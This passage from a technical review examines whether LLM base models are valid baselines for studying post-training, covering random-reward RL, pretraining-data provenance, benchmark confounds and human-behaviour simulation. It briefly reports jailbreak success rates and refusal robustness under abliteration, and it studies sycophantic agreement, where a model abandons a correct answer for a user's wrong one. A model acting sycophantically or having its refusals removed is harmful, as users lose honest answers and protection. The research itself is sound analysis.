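The second candidate is the training algorithm. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over different outputs. Clipping in GRPO could produce such a change. Let r be a token's new probability divided by its old one. GRPO stops raising the token's probability once r exceeds 1 + ε and stops lowering it once r falls below 1 − ε, but in either case it can still move the probability back the other way.

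With a clipping range of ε = 0.2, a token with an old probability of 0.9 can't exceed the upper limit, because its new probability would have to be above 1.08. It can fall below the lower limit of 0.72, after which training only pushes its probability up. A token with an old probability of 0.02 passes its upper limit at 0.024, after which training only pushes its probability down. Rewards assigned by coin toss can therefore make a model more likely to give the answers it already favoured, which raises its accuracy when those answers are mostly right.

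*Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes contamination because none of its training datasets appears among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math. If the list is complete, this is reasonable evidence about the problems used in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that the test problems were new to the model. The clean arithmetic experiment isn't decisive either. The model's most common answers to long calculations may often be wrong, and making it more confident in them would not help, with or without contamination. A better test would use fresh problems on which the base model's most common answer is usually right. If random rewards still brought no improvement, contamination would be the better explanation.

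Under either explanation, the gains came from something the base model already had, so a run with random rewards can serve as a control. Suppose correct rewards raise a score by 25 points and random rewards raise it by 18. Then only 7 of the 25 points clearly depend on distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A study that only compared the base model with the finished one would have attributed all 25 points to learning from correct answers.

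### When the researcher controls the pretraining data

Some studies find that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, and others find that it adds new skills. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, suspected that the disagreement arose because researchers didn't know what the base models had been trained on, so they pretrained their own, with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems.

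Each problem starts as a graph in which some quantities depend on others, and its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to reach the answer. A program then turns the graph into a story, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Every intermediate value is known, so Zhang and colleagues could require every step to be right, as well as the answer, before counting a solution as correct.

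To separate reliability from ability, they compared the score on a single attempt with the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability q each time, that chance is

1 − (1 − q)¹²⁸

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Raising the per-attempt chance to 50% makes the model ten times as likely to succeed on the first attempt but barely changes its 128-attempt score. If the model has no chance of solving a problem, its score stays at zero for any number of attempts, so if training raises the 128-attempt score on that problem, the model has probably gained an ability.

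In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then ran reinforcement learning on problems from four ranges of difficulty. On tests within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning improved first attempts but never the 128-attempt score, whichever problems it used. On harder tests, it consistently raised the 128-attempt score, by up to 42%, when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too hard, as one would expect if the model almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

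Differences in how well pretraining covers the tested tasks explain much of the disagreement over whether post-training adds new abilities. The studies that found none mostly tested mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, while those that found some used synthetic tasks that pretraining hardly covers.

A second experiment varied how much of one story setting a model saw in pretraining. The pretraining data included problems of every length up to 20 operations in a familiar setting, but only the simplest problems in the rare one. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at all lengths. The model failed to transfer its skill to the rare setting when that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but succeeded at 1%, even on problems with 20 operations. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026)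 proves a related result for a one-layer network, in which rewards amplify a slight initial competence only if the training set has enough easy examples.

The 1% threshold comes from a tiny model tested on a narrow family of puzzles, so it can't be assumed to hold for Qwen or Llama. But the experiment shows that a difference of less than one percentage point in pretraining data can determine whether reinforcement learning appears to work, and few developers describe their data that precisely.

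Zhang and colleagues also used part of a fixed computing budget for mid-training, with next-token prediction on problems close to those used in reinforcement learning. Combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Someone who used the mid-trained checkpoint as the baseline would attribute mid-training's contribution to the base model.

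These models are among the least base-like anyone could build in terms of where their data came from, since a program generated all their pretraining text and every problem came with a solution. They still support stronger conclusions about what post-training adds than Qwen2.5 does, because researchers can study post-training with almost any pretraining data if they know what it was and can change it.

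### Refusals and other dispositions

The same problem affects claims about a model's character, such as whether it refuses harmful requests because post-training taught it to. Safety Pretraining, a project from 2025, made it possible to study this one ingredient at a time. It released a series of 1.7-billion-parameter models that differ in their pretraining data:

- the raw mixture of text;
- only text that classifiers had rated as safe;
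- safe text plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones;
- safe and rewritten text, with either tags marking harmful content or dialogues in which an assistant refuses;
- all of these together.

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The version trained on safe and rewritten text, without added refusal dialogues, refused more of the harmful prompts than any other version. Refusals withstood abliteration best in the version that combined all the safety pretraining methods.

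The result for rewritten text suggests that cautionary passages can encourage a model to refuse even if they don't show an assistant refusing. Someone looking for the origin of refusals in a corpus would miss these passages by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that". Text about AI systems might have a similar effect. A model trained on many articles describing how chatbots decline dangerous requests, but on no transcripts, could still learn what usually follows the label "Assistant".

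The base models in *Beyond Safe Data* show how large the error in attribution could be. Jailbreak prompts worked about 10% of the time on the ordinary model and about 1% of the time on one pretrained with safety reflections. If fine-tuning brought both rates down to 1%, its measured effect would be about nine percentage points in the first model and almost nothing in the second. A reader who didn't know about the reflections might conclude from the second model that safe behaviour comes naturally from predicting text.

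The phrase "already present in the base model" doesn't identify where a trait came from. Finding a trait there shows that the model's own post-training wasn't needed to produce it, but the trait may come from human writing, crawled chatbot transcripts, synthetic text or the filtering of the corpus.

The original LLaMA refused harmful requests although its data predate ChatGPT, so human text can apparently be enough to produce refusals. Refusals in a model from 2026 may still have a different source, because that model has been exposed to several more possible causes.

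Pretraining the same model with and without the suspected text shows whether that text changes the model's behaviour. Comparing old and new base models doesn't, because they also differ in size, architecture and the rest of their data. Fine-tuning both versions in the same way and testing them again is also useful, because even a large difference between base models may disappear once both have been trained to behave the same way. If the difference remains, pretraining has added something that post-training did not replace.

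### Looking inside the two checkpoints

Some researchers compare the internal workings of a base model with those of its post-trained version. This can show what has changed even when the two models give similar answers, but it still relies on the base model as a baseline.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied why a model gives up a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. They gave the model a prompt in which the user says the answer is B, then replaced the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, with its output on the same prompt without the user's opinion. They scored the effect of the replacement, with 0 meaning no effect and 1 meaning that it fully restored the model's original preference.

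Chen and colleagues found that a few heads in the earlier layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct carried the user's opinion, and heads in later layers retrieved the answer. When they repeated the analysis on the base model, seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same. The late heads had almost the same average effect in both models (0.117 and 0.118), while the early heads averaged 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the instruction-tuned one. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies an existing mechanism for registering opinions and leaves answer retrieval unchanged.

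The base model received a different kind of prompt, however. Chen and colleagues wrote "The answer is (B)" as a plain statement instead of "I believe the answer is B" because, in their view, a model learns only in post-training that "I" means the user and "you" means the model. They used the same wording for the instruction-tuned model but kept its chat template, so the template may account for some of the amplification. The base model's prompt also has no user to flatter. A document that has asserted B is likely to assert it again, so a text predictor has reason to assign B a higher probability.

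The assumption about "I" and "you" would fail for a base model trained on many dialogues, as Olmo 3 Base was, and the study doesn't establish what was in Llama 3.1's pretraining data. If dialogues in that data had already strengthened the early heads, the base figure of 0.051 would include some of that effect, and the ratio of 2.3 between the checkpoints would understate the total effect of assistant-like data. The narrower claim, that Meta's post-training left most of these heads in place, doesn't depend on what the pretraining data contained.

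In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using the same plain-text prompt for both. In one test, the models judged whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. He measured how well each model's answers separated true from false statements, on a scale where 0 is chance, negative values mean the model reversed the two, and 4.54 is the maximum.

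| Model | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | +5.42 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 | +3.40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 | +2.57 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 | +2.30 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0 |
| Olmo 3 7B (Think) | 4.54 | 3.80 | −0.74 |

The Gemma figures are less reliable because its base models put at most a quarter of their probability on the words "True" and "False". In every base model, a simple classifier trained on the internal activations separated true statements from false ones perfectly, but several models didn't use this information when they answered. Laubrock replaced internal states of one checkpoint with those of the other and found that, from about the middle of the network onwards, the improvement was in the positions after the statement, where the model forms its answer. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning had also changed how earlier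 layers represented the statement itself.

Post-training appeared to teach OLMo 2 to use what it knew about negation, but it slightly harmed Olmo 3's performance, so studying either model alone would have been misleading. Laubrock suggests that the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 base models could already use this knowledge before post-training, presumably because their pretraining data contained material resembling instructions.

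The published data support a more specific version of that explanation. Laubrock searched Tülu 3, the set that Ai2 used to fine-tune OLMo 2, and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true. Ai2 later included part of that set in Olmo 3's mid-training. These examples may therefore have entered OLMo 2's training after its base checkpoint and Olmo 3's before it. Instruction data in general can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo 2's mid-training already included FLAN and its base model still misread negation. Ai2 has released intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3, so anyone could check whether the ability appears during mid-training.

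In Laubrock's other main test, models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Here post-training made their answers worse by an average of 0.34 on a similar scale, and he found no examples of this task in the fine-tuning data he searched. To test whether such examples could change the result, he fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model several times on the same 20,000 conversations, adding about 2,000 judgments of news texts in some runs.

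The score on new news texts was 4.28 with correct labels, 0.13 with random labels, and 0.04 with an unrelated question about the same texts. Correct labels also helped on texts from a local newspaper, but they lowered the score on short chat messages to −0.58, because AI-written chat can't be identified by the same signs as AI-written news.

This design is much less sensitive to the base model's pretraining data because every run started from identical weights. Instruction data in OLMo 2's pretraining can't explain the differences between the runs, though it may affect their size. Fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce the decline Laubrock had seen in Ai2's own version, so he concludes only that labels can set the direction of the change and leaves the cause of the original decline open.

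### Which criterion each question needs

To serve as a baseline for studying post-training, a base model needs to meet only the one criterion of the four that the conclusion depends on.

| Question | What must hold for the base model | Control if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| What did this developer's post-training change? | Phase: it comes just before that post-training | None for the data; test both models with the same prompts |
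| Does a reward teach a new skill? | Provenance: no examples of the skill, and no test questions, in its data | Pretraining on known data, fresh problems, and a run with random rewards |
| Does a reward do more than extra practice? | Objective: no rewards so far | Next-token training on similar problems with the same computation |
| Does a disposition come from human text? | Provenance: no text by or about assistants | Two models pretrained with and without that text |
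| Does assistant training create an internal mechanism? | Phase, and provenance as far as dialogues are concerned | The same fine-tuning applied to an earlier checkpoint |

The first question is the easiest to answer, and many studies could limit their claims to it by changing one sentence. The claim "Meta's post-training of Llama 3.1 amplified these heads" requires only the right pair of checkpoints and comparable prompts. The general claim "Post-training amplifies these heads" also requires the base model to resemble other base models. Averaging over several model families doesn't solve this problem if some developers moved the relevant data into pretraining and others didn't.

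Observable behaviour isn't in the table because it can't establish any of these conditions, but it is still useful as a warning. A base model that answers every bare question, as Qwen2.5 did, is a poor choice for measuring how models learn to answer. One that rarely answers may be suitable, but its developer's account of the training data is better evidence of that than its behaviour.

Most researchers cannot pretrain two large models to settle one question. They can instead take a checkpoint from before mid-training, fine-tune it the same way as the official base model, and compare both models' scores before and after fine-tuning. This would measure the effect of the whole mid-training stage, not just the instruction data, because mid-training also adds other new data and lowers the learning rate. Isolating the effect of the instruction data requires a second mid-training run without that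 data, much like Ai2's trial for Olmo 3, but this still takes far less compute than pretraining again.

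## Benchmark comparisons, models of human text and starting points for fine-tuning

Many people use base models without comparing them with their post-trained versions. Engineers rank base models on benchmarks to see whose pretraining worked best. Psychologists and economists use them as stand-ins for human readers and decision makers, and developers fine-tune the models for their own purposes. In each case, the label "base" leaves out something important.

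### Benchmark comparisons between base models

A benchmark comparison between two base models depends on what data each was trained on, because one may have had more practice at the kind of question in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured this effect in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* by testing 56 models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. Hugging Face's leaderboard listed all of them as "pretrained", and none of their technical reports mentioned fine-tuning. The researchers split the models into those from before and after November 2023, because around then reports began to mention instruction data in pretraining, documents rewritten as questions and answers, or data mixes chosen by benchmark score.

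To compare newer and older models at equal computation, they fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r

where A is accuracy, C the computation used in pretraining, c the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead. It came to 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some had scored at chance before it. Models pretrained with more computation still scored higher afterwards, so the fine-tuning had not erased every difference between models.

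The researchers also created such a lead themselves by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models. Those copies scored 8.6 points higher than the untouched ones on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups, the gap fell to 0.6 points.

The correction also changes how model families compare. On raw scores, Qwen 1.5, which had instruction data in its pretraining mix, looked better than Llama 2, and no Pythia model did better than chance. After fine-tuning, all three families followed much the same trend. Many newer models are still an improvement because they are small and trained on a great deal of text. They match older, larger models that used the same amount of training computation, and their smaller size means they cost less to run.

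### Practice at a format and leaked questions

A model can score high because it was trained on multiple-choice questions or because its training data included the test questions. New questions remove the second advantage, but a model trained on the format will still do well on them. A fair comparison therefore requires giving the other models the same training on the format.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated the two by changing how they asked the questions. In a cloze test, the prompt contains the question but no list of options. The scoring program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer after the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

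| Benchmark | Cloze test | Options listed | Options listed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

The first two columns use the same questions and answers, so a model that had memorised them should have done well in both. A model that had memorised only the letter of the right option should have kept its lead after the fine-tuning. The newer models' lead on these tests therefore seems to come mostly from practice at choosing among listed options, and they did not necessarily know more.

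Ai2 found that leaked benchmark questions don't always raise a model's score. While preparing Olmo 3, it mid-trained one model on the original data mix and another on a mix with benchmark questions removed. All of GSM8K had leaked into the original mix, yet the model trained on the cleaned mix scored higher on GSM8K, probably because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test. Cleaning did lower the score on DROP, but Ai2 had also removed over 60,000 of DROP's training examples, so the drop in score may reflect less training on that kind of question.

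Ai2 tested leaving instruction data and thinking traces out of an intermediate mid-training mix, in runs of 100 billion tokens each. The results give an idea of how much such data adds to a base model's scores.

| Benchmarks | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, science and mathematics | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 74.0 | 75.7 |
| Questions with written answers | 66.7 | 68.1 |
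| Mathematics | 43.1 | 48.7 |
| Code | 23.3 | 24.4 |
| Filling gaps in code | 29.2 | 31.9 |

These scores were measured before fine-tuning, so they don't separate ability from practice at the format. The large gain in mathematics probably comes partly from the thinking traces, many of which work through mathematical problems.

The rest of the mid-training mix can matter much more. Ai2 also tried a mix with no mathematics, code or thinking traces, and another with no question-answer or instruction data. The model trained on the first mix averaged 27.5 on mathematics, against 60.8 for the second, but it did better on multiple choice outside science, by 78.1 to 69.6. Both could be called base models, but a reader would learn almost nothing about their pretraining from ranking them.

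### Whether a base model's answers show how it reasons

Chan and colleagues object to any use of base models in studies of reasoning. They compare it to testing a tumour classifier on whether it can predict patients' gender. If the classifier did this less accurately for older patients, that would be weak evidence about a classifier trained to predict gender. Similarly, they argue, errors by a model trained to continue text can't establish how well a model trained to answer correctly would reason. Of the 23 studies they list as representative, 12 tested only base models.

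Correct answers can also mislead. Chan and colleagues discuss a mechanism that other researchers found in language models. It identifies the names in a passage, suppresses any that have already been repeated, and outputs the one that remains. This rule completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with C, which is valid. It also completes "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which does not follow. If a test contained only the first kind of problem, the model would appear to be reasoning logically.

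Developers may now curate pretraining data so heavily that the most plausible answer is usually the correct one. Chan and colleagues point again to the deliberate mistakes in good textbooks, and cite examples from OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, including a common error about supply and demand. These examples show that such passages exist, but not how often they follow the word "Answer". Olmo 3's mid-training mix contains about 101 million documents of quiz questions made from Reddit threads. If most of their answers are right, a wrong answer in that layout counts against the model, as it does with FineInstructions.

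The objection is therefore strong for a model like Pythia and weaker for Olmo 3 on a multiple-choice test. Fine-tuning either model on correct answers before testing would address most of the objection, but it would not help researchers who want to study the unmodified base model.

### Predicting how people read

Scientists who use a model as a stand-in for people need its probabilities to reflect what people write and do. Whether the probabilities do so depends on where the training data came from and on the training objective, since rewarding good responses doesn't preserve the frequencies in human text.

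People tend to read a word more slowly when the preceding words make it hard to predict. Researchers measure how unpredictable a word is with surprisal, −log₂ p(w | preceding words), where a language model supplies the probability p. In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) calculated surprisal with 26 models. They added it to a statistical model that already predicted reading times from word length and frequency, and measured how much the predictions improved. The reading times came from the Dundee Corpus, which records eye movements, and Natural Stories, in which people revealed the text at their own pace.

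| Model | Dundee: base | Dundee: tuned | Stories: base | Stories: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.33 | 8.97 | 6.41 | 7.07 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.21 | 8.67 | 4.51 | 5.60 |
| Falcon 7B | 9.08 | 11.18 | 7.61 | 8.54 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 (davinci-002, text-davinci-003) | 9.93 | 8.91 | 6.45 | 5.83 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 15.23 | none | 15.61 | none |

The direct effect of instruction tuning is inconsistent. Tuned models did better in 8 of the 14 comparisons that used surprisal. When two related measures based on entropy are included, they did worse in 19 of 34 comparisons.

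Among base models, those that predict text less well fit reading times better. Instruction tuning usually made models worse at predicting the text, so by this trend it should have improved their fit. In 32 of the 34 cases, the tuned model fit reading times less well than the trend implied, which is the stronger evidence against tuned models.

A model's size and amount of training affect how well its surprisal predicts reading times more than tuning does. The smallest GPT-2 scored nearly twice as high as Llama 2 70B on the Dundee data, a gap of 7 points, while tuning never changed a surprisal score by more than 2.1. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied model size and the amount of training data, and found that most models fitted best after about two billion tokens, or 0.03% of the tokens used to train Olmo 3's 7B model. *Reverse-Engineering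 the Reader* (2024) reports the same conflict between fitting reading times and predicting the next word, since models adjusted to do the first became worse at the second.

Synthetic pretraining data could still corrupt the word statistics a model learns from natural text. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that "manipulated text" in instruction tuning may have this effect. Suppose people use a certain word 1% of the time in some context and a chatbot uses it 10% of the time. If 1% of the relevant training text comes from the chatbot, the word's surprisal falls only from 6.64 bits to 6.52. If the share is 58%, as in Olmo 3's mid-training mix, it falls to 4.01.

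The effect should be smaller when the model has a long passage to read, because a longer passage gives more evidence of whether it resembles the synthetic part of the data. Kuribayashi and colleagues gave the models only the current sentence, which makes error more likely. They compared base models with tuned ones, and Oh varied model size and the amount of data, so neither study isolates the effect of synthetic text. A first test would be to measure one model's fit just before and just after mid-training.

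### Simulating decisions and opinions

The differences are larger when models predict what people will choose. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions by people who bargained over money, negotiated prices, decided whether to trust a seller, or played repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history so far, then compared the probability it assigned to a choice with what the person did.

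After the researchers excluded pairs that gave unusable or uninformative predictions, the base model had the higher correlation with human choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. In bargaining, its median advantage in correlation was 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those of 14 billion or more. In repeated matrix games, the advantage was only 0.04 and 0.11. The prompt format explains little of this, because base models still had the higher correlation about five times as often as post-trained models when both received plain text, or when both received the chat template. The reported tests probably overstate the statistical significance, because they treat the comparisons as independent and 97 of the 235 involve Qwen models.

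Post-trained models did better than base models when there was no history. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on games played once and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Even in bargaining, where base models won the later rounds by 82 to 4, post-trained models won the first round by 61 to 32. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts a model towards what people approve of or what theory recommends. Their results for single games support this, since the post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the game-theoretic solution, compared with 0.28 for the base models. Human choices had a correlation of 0.62 with that solution.

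Results on surveys are more mixed. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of opinions, moral choices, economic decisions and other judgments, and tests how well 45 models predict the distribution of a group's answers. A score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is no better than assigning every option equal probability. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 after instruction tuning. OLMo 2 32B rose from 15.9 to 19.8 after tuning, but the 7B version fell to −21.4.

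Tuning helped on questions where most people agreed and hurt where they were divided, because tuned models concentrate their probability on fewer answers. A prediction of 95% is right when 95% of people choose that option, but much worse than a guess of 50% when they split 60 to 40. Hu and colleagues also used a different method for each type of model. They read the base models' token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages, because tuned models did better that way. The scores therefore compare each type of model at its best and don't isolate the effect of tuning.

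Synthetic pretraining text should matter here if it narrows a model's predictions as post-training does. The results by model family provide only weak evidence on whether it matters. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, Qwen's base models won 82 to 15, so the instruction data that several Qwen generations had in pretraining did not remove their advantage. Llama's base models won 17 to 0, which would suggest that such data matters, but Falcon's won only 21 to 6, which weakens that inference.

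### Starting points for fine-tuning

A developer choosing a model to fine-tune needs to know more about its training phase than the name gives, particularly whether the learning rate had already been lowered. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with several learning rate schedules. One kept the rate constant after a short warm-up, and the others lowered it to a tenth of its peak or to zero. They then fine-tuned every model on Tülu 3 data and searched for the best fine-tuning rate for each, so a poorly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the results.

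The table shows how many points the constant schedule was ahead of the best schedule with any decay.

| Training before SFT | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B, with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In all six settings, models trained with the constant schedule did worse before fine-tuning but better after it. The differences are small, but a developer who chose the base model with the best benchmark scores would have ended up with a weaker model after fine-tuning.

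The runs with mid-training isolate the effect of annealing most clearly. Two of the 8B models had the same pretraining at a constant learning rate and the same mid-training data, but only one had its learning rate lowered to zero during mid-training. That model scored 2.1 points higher than the other before fine-tuning and 2.5 points lower afterwards.

Yano and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss around the final weights. If fine-tuning moved each weight by a small random amount with variance σ², the loss on the original text would rise by about

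½ · σ² · Tr(H)

where Tr(H), which they call sharpness, adds up how steeply the loss curves in the direction of each weight. Models with a decayed rate had two to three times the sharpness of those with a constant rate, so a change of the same size would do two to three times the damage. Real fine-tuning doesn't move weights at random, and the direct evidence is thin. Across the seven schedules for the 1B model, sharpness and scores after SFT had a correlation of −0.71, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 7% of the time.

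On this evidence, Arcee's TrueBase could be easier to adapt than its official base model. But TrueBase also had less training, whereas Yano and colleagues compared models with equal amounts of training. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, so the advantage might not hold under reinforcement learning.

The mid-training data matters most when it resembles the developer's own. In their mid-training experiments, Liu and colleagues measured this by comparing how often each token occurs in two collections of text. For a mid-training mix M and a fine-tuning dataset T, they calculated

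advantage = similarity(M, T) − similarity(C4, T)

where C4 is the web text they used for pretraining. The correlation between this number and the improvement after fine-tuning was 0.87 for their smallest model, and weaker for larger ones. Someone fine-tuning a model to write Python should therefore prefer a checkpoint with code in its mid-training.

A model's earlier practice at answering questions probably matters most to a developer with few fine-tuning examples. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older base models needed pretraining on the scale of Pythia 6.9B to score above chance on MMLU, but after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, models on the scale of Pythia 410M did so too. A developer with that much task data can give an older model the practice it lacks, but with a few hundred examples, it may be better to start from a model that already answers questions.

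Familiarity with a chat format is similarly useful, but Ai2's trial with unfamiliar chat tokens suggests that the benefit is specific to the markup. A developer with little data can avoid that problem by separating turns in a way the base model has already seen. A developer who wants a model to write fiction or imitate forum users may instead have to train away habits left by instruction data.

For most released models, nobody outside the company can compare these starting points. Ai2 made this possible for the five Olmicro models by publishing 1,707 intermediate checkpoints from all three training stages. A researcher can fine-tune from a checkpoint saved before or after mid-training, or restart a run from an earlier checkpoint with a different data mix or learning rate. Repeating the smallest model's pretraining takes about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors.
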